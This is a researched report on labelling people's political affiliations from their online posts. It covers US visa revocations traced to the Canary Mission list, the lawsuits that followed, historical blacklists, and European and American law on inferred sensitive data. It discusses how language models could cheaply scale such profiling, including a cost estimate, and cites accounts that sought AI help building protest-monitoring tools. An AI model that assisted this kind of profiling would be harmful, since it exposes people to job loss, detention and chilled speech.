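Researchers studying polarisation often need data on people's political leanings, but usually only as totals. Sokoto and colleagues examined whether Bluesky users block right-wing people more than left-wing ones. They used a classifier to label users as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral from their profiles and up to ten posts each. Among 4.7 million users with at least ten posts, 41.3 per cent of the left-leaning and 39.5 per cent of the right-leaning were on blocklists, compared with 26.8 per cent of the neutral. This is evidence against the common belief that Bluesky mainly excludes the right.

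The comparison is not conclusive, because classification errors could hide a real difference between the two rates. Other researchers can check for such errors by testing the classifier on people whose politics they know. They don't need the stance it assigned to each of the 4.7 million accounts, and publishing those stances would create a political register of people who never agreed to be in one.

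Removing usernames from such a register would not make it safe. If it kept the text of the posts, anyone could search for a sentence and find its author. If it kept the posts' ID numbers, a short program could retrieve the accounts. Lermen and colleagues' experiments suggest that even summaries can be enough to identify some people.

Public availability is a poor reason to republish information in a more convenient form. In 2016 two Danish researchers, Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Bjerrekær, released a dataset of nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including their usernames and answers to questions about subjects such as politics, religion and sex. They argued that the data was already available on the site. But users expected people looking for a partner to read their answers, and the dataset let anyone sort all the users in it by answer. The repository took the files down after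 OkCupid complained, but others could already have copied them.

Bono and colleagues were more careful in their study of 427,118 Bluesky users, which used measures that included the political bias of the websites people linked to. Although Bluesky's terms did not restrict the collection of public data, the researchers released no raw data and published only anonymous totals. Balduf and colleagues, for ethical reasons, did not try to find out which labellers people subscribed to. Subscriptions can be revealing, since someone who subscribes to a labeller that flags transphobia probably has views on the subject.

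When researchers withhold their data, others cannot check the labels. One solution is to measure accuracy on volunteers. The survey that Alizadeh and colleagues reused had asked people for both their usernames and their politics, so researchers could use it to test a classifier without labelling anyone who had not agreed to take part. Researchers who need to share more can give the data to named colleagues under an agreement that forbids them to contact or identify anyone and requires them to delete the records of people who withdraw.

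Researchers who keep labels on individual accounts should record the model used, its confidence and the date, and allow "unknown" as a label. Otherwise a low-confidence guess from 2024 could look like an established fact to someone opening the file years later. Researchers should also tell the people they labelled whenever they act on the labels, as the Zurich researchers did, even if they can only do so after the experiment. In the EU, they have further duties under data-protection law, whatever an ethics committee approves.

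## Court records and case reports: what happened to people who were listed

People on a blocklist can lose readers, and people flagged in a screening report can lose a job interview. The consequences were more severe in 2025, when the American government took thousands of names, most of them from an activist website, investigated the people listed and arrested several foreign students. Professors' associations sued, and the trial made public internal government documents that show how a label on a website could lead to jail.

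### From a website to an arrest

Canary Mission is an anonymously run website that profiles students, professors and organisations. It says it documents those who "promote hatred of the USA, Israel and Jews". A fuller version of the statement, in Working Immigrants' *DHS used private sources to identify foreign students* (2025), adds that it investigates the far right and far left as well as anti-Israel activists. The Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represent the professors, describes it as a right-wing, pro-Israel site that catalogues people it considers anti-Israel.

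The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum of Decision* (2026), a ruling in a later case in which both sides agreed on the facts, records how the government described its purpose. President Trump's executive order of 20 January 2025 committed the government to ensuring that noncitizens in the country did not "bear hostile attitudes" towards it or support foreign terrorists. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said officials should revoke a visa if they would have refused it had they known about the person's activities. John Armstrong, a senior State Department official, testified that the department had no policy of revoking visas for protected speech.

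The names passed through these steps:

1. In early 2025 an intelligence office within Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) received more than 5,000 names of people involved in protests about Israel. Some were American citizens.
2. A group of analysts known as the "Tiger Team" searched public sources, ran other checks and wrote between 100 and 200 "reports of analysis".
3. ICE sent the State Department referral letters about roughly 10 to 50 people.
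4. State Department staff wrote memos recommending action, and Rubio or a senior official decided whether to revoke a visa or declare the person deportable.
5. Immigration agents arrested several of the people concerned.

When a lawyer suggested in court that at least 75 per cent of the names came from Canary Mission, Peter Hatch, the intelligence office's most senior official, agreed that most of them did. He said he needed the Tiger Team because a normal unit could not have handled the workload.

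Between 2 and 4 per cent of the names led to a report. The government cannot deport citizens, and there were too many names for the analysts to follow their usual practice of reporting on everyone they reviewed, so they wrote reports only on people who had protested. The low percentage therefore doesn't show that Canary Mission was wrong about the rest, or that the analysts were especially careful.

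After the professors' trial in Boston, Judge William Young (2025) found in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* that officials had approved action in almost every case passed up the chain. Andre Watson, the ICE official who signed the referral letters, testified that he had referred every case in which he received a report. According to the agreed facts, however, the State Department takes no action on 25 to 30 per cent of referrals about temporary visa holders. That looks inconsistent with the judge's finding, but the figure may cover ordinary referrals as well as those about protesters.

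Nobody defined the labels. Hatch had no definition of "supporting terrorist organizations" and said that his analysts looked for indicators and left the judgement to others. Armstrong never received guidance on what counted as antisemitism and relied on what he called a common understanding in society. He thought a call to limit American military aid to Israel could count against a visa holder. According to the State Department's own website, criticism of Israel similar to criticism of other countries is not antisemitic. Without definitions, nobody can work out what share of the labels was correct.

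### Rümeysa Öztürk's file

Rümeysa Öztürk was a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University in Massachusetts. In her file, the description of her changed as it moved between offices.

| Date | Event | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Opinion article in the student newspaper | Öztürk and co-authors criticised Tufts for not adopting student resolutions, including one to divest from Israeli companies |
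| 6 February 2025 | Canary Mission post | Called her an anti-Israel activist and a supporter of the movement to boycott Israel |
| 17 March 2025 | ICE report | No criminal history; attached the post, her article and a news story about a suspended student group |
| 21 March 2025 | Referral letter | Her "associations" might indicate support for a designated terrorist organisation |
| 21 March 2025 | State Department memo | No evidence of antisemitic activity or of public support for terrorism |
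| 21 March 2025 | Decision | Armstrong approved revoking her visa |
| 25 March 2025 | Arrest | Officers arrested her outside her home and took her to a jail in Louisiana |

Öztürk had signed the article, so nobody needed to infer her view of the university's investments. The inferred label was support for terrorism. She belonged to Graduate Students for Palestine, which had joined Tufts Students for Justice in Palestine in rejecting the university's response to the resolutions. Tufts later suspended Students for Justice in Palestine over signs that, according to a news story, showed weapons and called for a student intifada. ICE's analysts could not find pictures of the signs. Watson claimed no direct connection between Öztürk and the suspended group, but he treated her association with its cause as a possible sign of support for terrorists. This was guilt by association, and the people who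 inferred it used a search engine rather than a statistical model.

Four days before Öztürk's arrest, Stuart Wilson, the State Department official who reviewed the referral, rejected the inference. He wrote that ICE had shown no evidence that she took part in whatever got the second group suspended. He still recommended revoking her visa, since the law leaves that to the department's discretion, and advised doing so "silently", without notifying her.

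Armstrong relied partly on the false version. He testified that one of the "key things" in his decision was that Öztürk had written the article with Students for Justice in Palestine, although Wilson had reported only that her group and theirs backed the same proposals. A homeland security spokesperson said that the article glorified terrorists. Öztürk spent 45 days in detention before a federal court ordered her release on constitutional grounds. The government kept trying to deport her until April 2026, when she decided to return to Turkey.

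Other files show how repetition can make a label look better supported than it is. On 10 March 2025, ICE reported that, according to "open-source reporting", Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, spread Hamas propaganda. Its analysts concluded from his accounts that he "appears to post pro-Palestine content". Four days later, Watson's letter described him as "actively supporting Hamas terrorism". Armstrong quoted that phrase in his memo, adding that his own staff had found nothing further on antisemitic conduct. Rubio quoted it again and wrote that he deferred to the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, although Hatch's analysts there had left the judgement to others. The government's one other fact was that Khan Suri's father-in-law, Ahmed Yousef, was a former adviser to a Hamas leader, which is little evidence of Khan Suri's own views.

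The cases also moved quickly. ICE finished its report on Mahmoud Khalil, a protest leader at Columbia University and a permanent resident, on 6 March 2025, and agents arrested him two days later. Watson's letter cited his presence at a protest where people handed out Hamas flyers. Armstrong noted that ICE had identified no other ground for deporting him, such as material support for terrorism. Khalil was detained until 20 June.

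### What the record shows about AI

On 6 March 2025, the day ICE completed its report on Khalil, the news site Axios reported that the State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Citing senior officials, it said the department would use AI to help review the social-media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas.

The State Department used the name "Catch And Revoke" in the title of a cable dated 28 February 2025. The cable is among the documents that the court unsealed in January 2026, which the Knight First Amendment Institute lists. The rest of the title concerns the timely processing of messages in the visa system and does not mention AI. A cable from the following month deals with vetting visa applicants' social media.

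According to the agreed facts about the Canary Mission list, analysts did the searching and writing, so the arrests in the Boston trial record began with a list that people compiled. Anyone could find everything in Öztürk's file by typing her name into a search engine. The claim that AI helped to find visa holders rests on Axios's sources and on allegations in a separate lawsuit in New York. In November 2025 Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, said that the State Department had revoked tens of thousands of visas. He did not say how many of those decisions involved speech or how many began with a program's inference.

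The record shows that a language model would matter most by making up for a shortage of analysts, which was one reason Hatch's office wrote so few reports. Lermen and colleagues paid one to four dollars per person for an agent's web search. At that rate, looking up 5,000 people whose names are already known should cost about $20,000 at most, and the agent could write the reports too.

### The lawsuits

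The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued on 25 March 2025, the day of Öztürk's arrest. Judge Young heard 15 witnesses that July. On 30 September he ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by pursuing an unwritten policy of arresting and deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech. He found that they meant to punish a few people publicly to silence others. He thought the junior officials seemed well-intentioned, but saw almost no sign that anyone had seriously asked whether political speech could count as support for terrorism.

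In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also tried to make it easier for members of the two associations to challenge changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court suspended that part of his order, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. In its appeal brief, AAUP (2026) defends the ruling and argues that immigration law does not bar the courts from hearing the case. The government filed its latest response on 29 October 2026, and the parties are waiting for an oral argument date.

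The Stanford Daily, a student newspaper, and an anonymous former student sued in California to challenge the law itself, in particular two provisions that let the secretary of state revoke visas and declare people deportable. On 28 August 2026 Judge Noël Wise ruled that both are unconstitutional when the government applies them to protected speech. The Associated Press (2026) reported the ruling as a victory for the newspaper. Wise adopted Young's findings of fact, so her ruling adds legal weight to his but little new evidence about the arrests. However, the government's lawyers could have listed findings they disputed in her court, and they listed none.

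An immigration tribunal has since reached the opposite conclusion. Mohsen Mahdawi, a permanent resident and Columbia student, was another protester with a Canary Mission profile, and agents arrested him after he took his citizenship test. On 4 December 2026 the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, ordered his removal. It accepted that he has First Amendment rights but held that deporting him for lawful speech does not violate them, according to the ACLU's *Mohsen Mahdawi Appeals Deportation Order Based on Lawful Speech* (2026). He has appealed to the court considering Young's ruling, and the government cannot remove him in the meantime.

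The New York case, UAW v. State Department, is the one about AI. The United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued in October 2025. The *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote for them, alleges that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search noncitizens' posts for views it dislikes, then threatens and punishes people for them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the unions also object to a requirement that some visa holders make their profiles public when they reapply. That rule would remove the protection of a private account.

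The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the unions lack standing, the legal news service Law360 reported. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. People who say that surveillance has made them cautious have struggled to show such an injury since *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), when the Supreme Court held that feeling inhibited by an Army programme for collecting information about civilians' politics was not enough. The unions claim harm beyond such caution. According to their complaint, members have withdrawn from leadership roles and avoided union elections, and some prospective members have decided not to join.

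On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case, as EFF (2026) announced. *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (Femia, 2026) calls the ruling the unions' first major win. The ruling does not establish that the alleged AI programme exists or works as the unions say, because at this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would be enough to support a legal claim. The unions now have a chance to obtain the government's records, which could show what role AI played.

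### Evidence that people held back

The lawsuits contain the most detailed evidence of a chilling effect on people who feared being labelled. The strongest evidence comes from the Stanford case, because the government accepted the facts. Noncitizen writers declined to cover protests and the war in Gaza. One student editor resigned because of their visa status, and several people asked the newspaper to take down their published articles. Sources stopped speaking on the record.

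The anonymous plaintiff, Jane Doe, had belonged to Students for Justice in Palestine, and Canary Mission had published a profile of her. After reading about the arrests, she deleted her main social-media account and stopped attending protests. Her only remaining public sign of her views was a pair of watermelon earrings, a Palestinian symbol that she could quickly take off. As far as she knew, the government had taken no action against her. She would not appear in any count of people arrested, and ICE would have recorded only her name on a list, so counting the 10 to 50 referrals would miss most of the harm.

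Five professors, two of them citizens, also testified under oath at the Boston trial. Veena Dubal, the AAUP's general counsel, said that the organisation no longer heard from its noncitizen members and called this an "existential threat" to it. Lawyers could cross-examine these witnesses, so their testimony is stronger evidence than a press statement, but the plaintiffs chose them. Testimony from five people can show that the effect exists, but not how common it is.

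The unions make the broadest claims but are the least able to measure them. They allege that thousands of members are holding back, including citizens who fear drawing attention to noncitizen relatives and colleagues. None of the three unions records its members' citizenship, so they cannot say what share of their noncitizen members is holding back. In surveys of members, most UAW respondents who knew of the programme said they had changed their behaviour, as did a smaller share of the Communications Workers' respondents.

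A survey like this reveals little about members who did not reply. Suppose a union writes to 10,000 members, 300 answer, and 180 of those, or 60 per cent, say they have changed their behaviour. The true figure for all members could be anywhere from 1.8 per cent, if nobody else changed anything, to 98.8 per cent, if everybody else did. The survey's figure could be too high or too low, because frightened members have the strongest reason to answer but also the strongest reason not to put their fears in writing. Counting only people who knew of the programme also raises the figure, because people who have never heard of the surveillance cannot change their behaviour in response to it.

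None of this evidence includes a comparison group. A researcher could compare how much noncitizen and citizen students posted about Gaza before and after March 2025, although the war and the protests also changed over those months. Sokoto and colleagues estimated that people posted more after others put them on Bluesky blocklists, so listing alone does not always silence people, but visa holders had seen what could happen to people who were listed.

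### Posts about Charlie Kirk

After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in Utah on 10 September 2025, volunteers collected posts by people who seemed to welcome his death and sent them to employers. The anonymous operators of one website asked for submissions and said they had received tens of thousands. Reuters later counted more than 600 people whom employers had dismissed, suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined.

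The labellers mostly read what people had posted under their own names, so they had little to infer. But they applied the label too broadly, reporting people who had only criticised Kirk's opinions along with those who had mocked the killing. They also sometimes named the wrong person. A school district in Wisconsin had to explain that one of its administrators had not written a post that strangers attributed to her. Some of those who lost their jobs went to court, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the University of South Dakota from dismissing an art professor.

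Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, also invited the public to send him such comments by foreigners. In October 2025 the State Department published six examples of people whose visas it had revoked for having "celebrated" the killing. That description fits the Brazilian who wrote that Kirk had "DIED TOO LATE" better than the South African who mocked his mourners. Three days later the department posted that it had heard Bluesky was a great place to research visa revocations. By the time of the August 2026 ruling, Jane Doe was also citing these cases as a reason for her silence.

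### The Postal Service's analysts

Government monitoring has also targeted the right. In March 2021 analysts at the US Postal Inspection Service, the Postal Service's police force, circulated a bulletin about protests planned for that month. They had read posts on Facebook, Parler and Telegram, and described some of the accounts as right-leaning. They acknowledged that they had no intelligence pointing to specific threats. Yahoo News published the bulletin in April.

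The postal inspectors used keyword searches. The Postal Service's inspector general reported in 2022 that some of these searches had exceeded the inspectors' legal authority because the keywords had no connection with the mail. The label "right-leaning" was probably accurate for many of the accounts, but it had no bearing on whether their owners were dangerous. As far as is publicly known, nobody lost a job or was arrested because of the bulletin. It embarrassed the service politically and led to the unit being renamed.

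### The British construction blacklist

The best example of a secret list's effect over many years is older than language models. In February 2009 investigators from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, searched the Consulting Association's premises and found files on 3,213 people in the building trade. More than 40 construction companies had paid Ian Kerr, who ran the association, to check the names of job applicants.

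The companies' own managers supplied many of the entries, which recorded union membership, safety complaints and political opinions, mixed with gossip. Many of the union labels were true, which made the list useful to employers. Workers who were out of work for years could only suspect the reason, because companies did not tell them they had been rejected after a check. Nobody could correct false entries because the file's existence was secret.

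Dave Smith, an engineer who had raised safety concerns, obtained a 36-page file on himself. An employment tribunal accepted in 2012 that he had suffered because of his union activities, but he lost his claim because he had worked through an agency and was not an employee. Kerr paid a £5,000 fine for breaking data-protection rules. In 2016 eight large construction companies apologised and paid compensation to hundreds of workers, seven years after the raid and, for some, decades after they were first refused work.

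This case is closer than the student arrests to what hill_repeats has to fear. When employers consult a hidden file while hiring, there is no arrest to protest and no public decision to appeal. Kerr's card files were limited to people whom somebody had reported, whereas someone using a language model could open a file on anyone who had posted.

### Requests to AI companies

OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned give direct evidence that people want language models for this purpose. In February 2025 the company described users who had asked ChatGPT to help with code and sales material for a monitoring tool. According to that material, the tool collected posts about protests in Western countries and sent reports to the Chinese authorities. It seemed to run on other companies' models.

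In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning more accounts that it suspected had links to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help planning a tool that would search several platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from western China, and others whom the authorities considered high-risk. The label in the second case would probably have come from official records rather than from a guess about posts.

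OpenAI could see what the users asked for, but not whether anyone built or used the tools. These reports don't name anyone who was labelled, so we can't check any label or trace its consequences. They are evidence of intent by people who said they had, or hoped for, a government client.

AI companies are also accused of monitoring people themselves. *The American Prospect* claimed in September 2026 that Anthropic monitors activists, and the company has responded. The important questions for the activists are whether anyone recorded affiliations against their names, how they did so, and who received the result.

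## What the law says about inferred affiliations

A person's legal options against a label depend on where they live, who applied it and whether it is true. Suppose an American runs a website naming 2,000 people as "probable members" of Clear Skies, an invented environmental protest movement. A language model read their public posts, matched the accounts to real names and gave each person a probability of membership. The site lists the woman behind harbour_wren at 80 per cent, mostly because of her electric car, although she has never heard of Clear Skies. It gives the same figure for Marta, a nurse in Lisbon, who has belonged to the movement for years without mentioning it online.

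### Whether a guess is sensitive data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. It probably covers Marta's entry even though the owner is American, because it also applies to foreign organisations that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. The owner could not avoid the law by calling the site a private hobby. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected that defence from a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page.

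Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, trade-union membership and certain other sensitive facts, unless one of ten exceptions applies. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the EU Court of Justice applied this rule to inferred facts. Lithuania required people who received public funds to file declarations of interest and published them online, including details of any "spouse, cohabitee or partner" (Inside Privacy, *Special category data by inference*). A partner's name is an ordinary fact, but a reader can usually work out someone's sexual orientation from it, so the Court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data. The decision makes it much harder to argue that a post about charging a car reveals no political opinion. The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special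 Category Data"*, reads the ruling as covering any data that could indirectly reveal one of the protected facts, including political views and union membership.

In 2023 the Court held that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the organisation was not trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that online pharmacy orders were health data even though the customer was only probably the person who would take the medicine. The word "probable" on the Clear Skies site therefore gives its owner little protection.

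Lee and colleagues found that a model can draw political clues from talk about cars and pop singers, so under this reading almost any post might count as sensitive data once a good enough model exists. Regulators could not enforce such a broad rule against every forum, and the Court will probably have to limit it. The rule would still cover the Clear Skies site under almost any such limit, because the site publishes the political conclusion itself.

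### Whether public posts lift the prohibition

One of the ten exceptions covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". Marta's posts were open to everyone, so the owner would rely on it.

The Court interpreted the exception narrowly in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) records that Meta was collecting data about its users' visits to other websites and linking that data to their accounts. The Court held that visiting a website does not make the visit public, and that clicking a "Like" button makes the click public only if the user has explicitly chosen, with full knowledge of the settings, to show it to an unlimited number of people.

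The next case came closer to Marta's situation. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation during a public panel discussion. The Court accepted that he might have made it manifestly public and left that for Austria's supreme court to decide, according to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems*. But his statement did not permit a social network to process other data about his orientation, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024). If Marta told a newspaper that she belonged to Clear Skies, the site might be able to repeat it, but the interview would not permit it to search her posts for more about her affiliation.

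Neither case involved an inference drawn entirely from public posts. But the exception applies to what a person made public, and Marta published remarks about her week, not her membership. The same reasoning would protect hill_repeats, who published his start times but not his religion. This reasoning resembles Rumbold and Wilson's position in the philosophical dispute over public information, though the Court reached it by interpreting a statute.

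The owner also needs an ordinary legal basis under Article 6. The most likely one is a "legitimate interest", which applies only if the processing is strictly necessary for that interest and the listed person's rights do not outweigh it. In the Meta case, the Court added that the company must have told users what the interest was, but the owner told nobody.

Journalism is a better defence. The GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and the Court has said that people who are not professional journalists can benefit. A reporter who exposes a police chief as a secret member of a violent group has a strong claim to this defence, while someone who publishes a table of 2,000 private citizens with percentages has a weak one, although national laws differ.

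### Seeing, correcting and deleting a label

Marta can ask the owner for a copy of her data and for its source. In a case about an examiner's comments on an exam script, the Court held that opinions about a person can be personal data. It had earlier held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not personal data, so she might receive the label and the posts behind it without the reasoning that connects them.

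The right to correction is less useful when the entry is a guess. If Marta had never belonged to Clear Skies, she could ask the owner to correct her entry, but he might answer that the model did produce 80 per cent, and she would probably be unable to prove the figure wrong.

Deletion avoids this problem. People can demand that an organisation erase data it has processed unlawfully, and Article 9 applies to false labels as well as true ones. Marta can therefore ask for her label to be deleted without saying or proving whether it is true.

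If an employer relied heavily on the percentage, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions might also apply. The rule generally forbids such decisions when they have serious effects, and it is stricter when they use sensitive data. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court held that automatically producing a score can itself count as an automated decision when someone else relies heavily on it.

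Regulators can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but collecting the money from an American with no European property is hard. Several European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial-recognition database from online photographs, and have struggled to make it pay. Marta might do better to ask Google to stop showing the site when someone searches for her name. The Court held in 2019 that a search engine may keep a link to sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. Even if Google removed the link, anyone with the page's address could still read it.

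Penalties for individuals can also be small. In 2008, when Britain still applied EU data-protection law, someone published the names of more than 10,000 members of the British National Party, a far-right party. A court fined a former member £200 after he admitted his part in the leak.

### Changes under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. An earlier draft would have limited the strictest protection to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly, undoing much of the Lithuanian ruling. The Commission dropped that change before publishing the proposal (Brandstätter, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*, 2025). Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped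 from GDPR amendments*, 2025).

The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not always be personal merely because somebody could use it to identify a person. A company that stored political labels on pseudonymous accounts such as harbour_wren might then have argued that the GDPR did not cover the labels, even though language models can sometimes identify the accounts' owners. The member states rejected this change in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition and added rules on pseudonymised data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

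Another proposal would allow some sensitive data to be used in developing and operating AI. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, the Commission meant this for organisations that do not aim to process such data but end up with some anyway. It might help a company whose training text happened to include Marta's posts, but it would not help the Clear Skies site, which exists to find out people's politics.

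The most disputed change concerns ordinary personal data. The member states want to let companies train AI on it without consent by relying on a legitimate interest. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that people would keep a right to object, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", including the use of old posts by people who have never used an AI product. That is an opponent's reading, and the change would not by itself remove Article 9's separate protection for political opinions. It could matter more for labels outside Article 9, such as "Taylor Swift fan", from which someone might later infer a person's political party.

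None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree its own position before negotiating with the member states. In June, MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that a draft by two of its committees largely preserved people's existing rights over their data. Rudl wrote in October that Parliament's position was due in February, but in December *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that divisions in Parliament's largest group had since paused the talks.

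### Why the AI Act's ban does not cover text

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has banned AI systems that sort individuals by using biometric data to infer their political opinions, trade-union membership, religion and some other traits. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which can include their face, voice or way of walking. The ban does not cover the Clear Skies site because the content of a post about car chargers is something the person wrote rather than a measurement of the person.

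The Commission's 2025 guidelines give an example of a banned system, one that guesses social-media users' political orientation from biometric data in their photographs in order to send them political messages. A system that made the same guess from the photo captions would fall outside the ban, however accurate or harmful it was. The ban is among the rules that lawmakers wrote mainly with cameras and bodies in mind, such as limits on live facial recognition by police. They left inferences from text largely to the GDPR.

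The guidelines suggest that writing style does not count as biometric, although one could argue that it is a behavioural characteristic, as typing rhythm is. In discussing a separate ban on inferring emotions at work and at school, they treat typing patterns as biometric but not the analysis of written text.

Other parts of the Act could apply. It prohibits scoring people on their social behaviour or predicted characteristics if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated setting. This might cover an employer who rejected Marta for her 80 per cent, although lawmakers drafted the ban with broader scoring schemes in mind. The Act also treats AI systems that screen job applicants as high-risk, which brings duties on testing and human oversight. However, Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk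 duties.

### Membership lists and the American Constitution

In the United States, the leading case on membership lists is *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). In 1956, Alabama tried to expel the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, and a state court ordered it to hand over records that included the names and addresses of its members in Alabama. The NAACP produced most of the records but withheld the names of ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000 for contempt. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP. Members whose names had come out in the past had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, and the justices reasoned that disclosure would drive members away and deter others from joining.

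The protection is not absolute. In 1928 the Court had allowed New York to demand a membership list from the Ku Klux Klan, and in 1958 it distinguished that case partly because of the Klan's violence. More importantly for harbour_wren, the Constitution restrains governments, not private website owners. It is also uncertain how far the 1958 ruling helps when officials infer who the members are. Alabama needed a court order because only the NAACP had the list. An agency that compiles a similar list from public posts doesn't force anyone to hand anything over, although the members may be just as frightened.

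The First Amendment also protects the website's owner. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, boycotted white merchants in the 1960s, and volunteers wrote down the names of Black shoppers who broke the boycott. Organisers read the names aloud at meetings and printed them in a newspaper. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that speech does not lose its protection simply because it may embarrass people or pressure them to act.

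A list can lose that protection if it amounts to a threat. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against anti-abortion activists whose posters and website named doctors. The website struck through the names of doctors who had been murdered. The Clear Skies site has nothing comparable, so harbour_wren could not rely on that case unless its owner went much further.

### Federal records of lawful speech

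The Privacy Act of 1974 would apply if a federal agency copied the site's list. Section 552a(e)(7) forbids agencies from maintaining records describing how individuals exercise their First Amendment rights, which include speech, religion and association. The law defines "maintain" to include collecting and using a record, so an agency can break the rule without publishing anything.

The law makes exceptions for records that a statute or the individual expressly authorises, and for records "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". The law enforcement exception matters most, and appeals courts disagree about how long it applies. The appeals court in Washington, DC, held in 1996 that an agency may keep a record that was pertinent when it was collected. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), the appeals court for the western states held that the record must remain pertinent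 to an ongoing activity. It ordered the FBI to delete a 2004 memo about the editors of the website Antiwar.com.

The Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents. It covers Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident, but did not cover Rümeysa Öztürk, who held a student visa. Even citizens have trouble winning damages, because they must show that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully, and the Supreme Court held in 2012 that damages do not cover mental distress alone. Someone who stopped posting out of fear would usually have no financial loss to claim.

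### State privacy laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but many states have passed their own. These laws protect political opinions less than the GDPR does. California's list of sensitive information includes religious beliefs and union membership but omits political opinions. Virginia's includes religious beliefs but neither political opinions nor union membership. In many states, voters register with a party and campaigns can obtain the register, so someone might be able to look up harbour_wren's party instead of inferring it.

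Some states regulate inferences. Colorado's rules define "sensitive data inferences", which include guesses about a person's religious beliefs, and generally require consent for them. California counts an inference as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask a business to disclose such inferences, even those drawn from public sources.

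However, these laws exempt information that people have made public themselves, and a company would argue that a label drawn from public posts should be exempt too. The attorney general's reasoning suggests that the posts are exempt and the label is not, but it predates California's wider exemption for self-published information, which took effect in 2023. California's law would probably not cover the Clear Skies site anyway, because the site is free and names only 2,000 people. The law applies to businesses with large revenues, those that handle at least 100,000 people's data, and those that earn most of their income from selling or sharing personal data.

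Selling the list to employers would bring its owner under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers companies that supply reports on people's character or reputation for hiring decisions. The Act requires reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, lets people dispute errors, and requires employers to show applicants the report before rejecting them because of it. These protections are the closest American equivalent to the European right of correction, but whether they apply depends on what the report is for.

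### Suing over a false label

A false label can be defamation, which is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Marta would have no defamation case in an American court, because her label is true. harbour_wren's label is false, and a famous precedent involves a similar mistake. In 1969 a magazine published by the John Birch Society, a far-right group, called the Chicago lawyer Elmer Gertz a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter". The Supreme Court ruled in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that private individuals need not show, as public figures must, that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Gertz won $400,000, but only after more than a decade of litigation.

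harbour_wren would face further obstacles:

- Her reputation must suffer. Many of her neighbours may think no worse of an environmental protester.
- She would generally have to prove that she is not a member, at least if the subject is one of public concern.
- The owner could say that "probable" marks an opinion. American courts protect opinions more readily when the publisher shows the facts behind them, so a site that linked to her posts about the car would be safer than one that gave only the percentage.
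- She must show fault. Publishing names without testing the method's error rate looks careless, but a disclaimer might help the owner.

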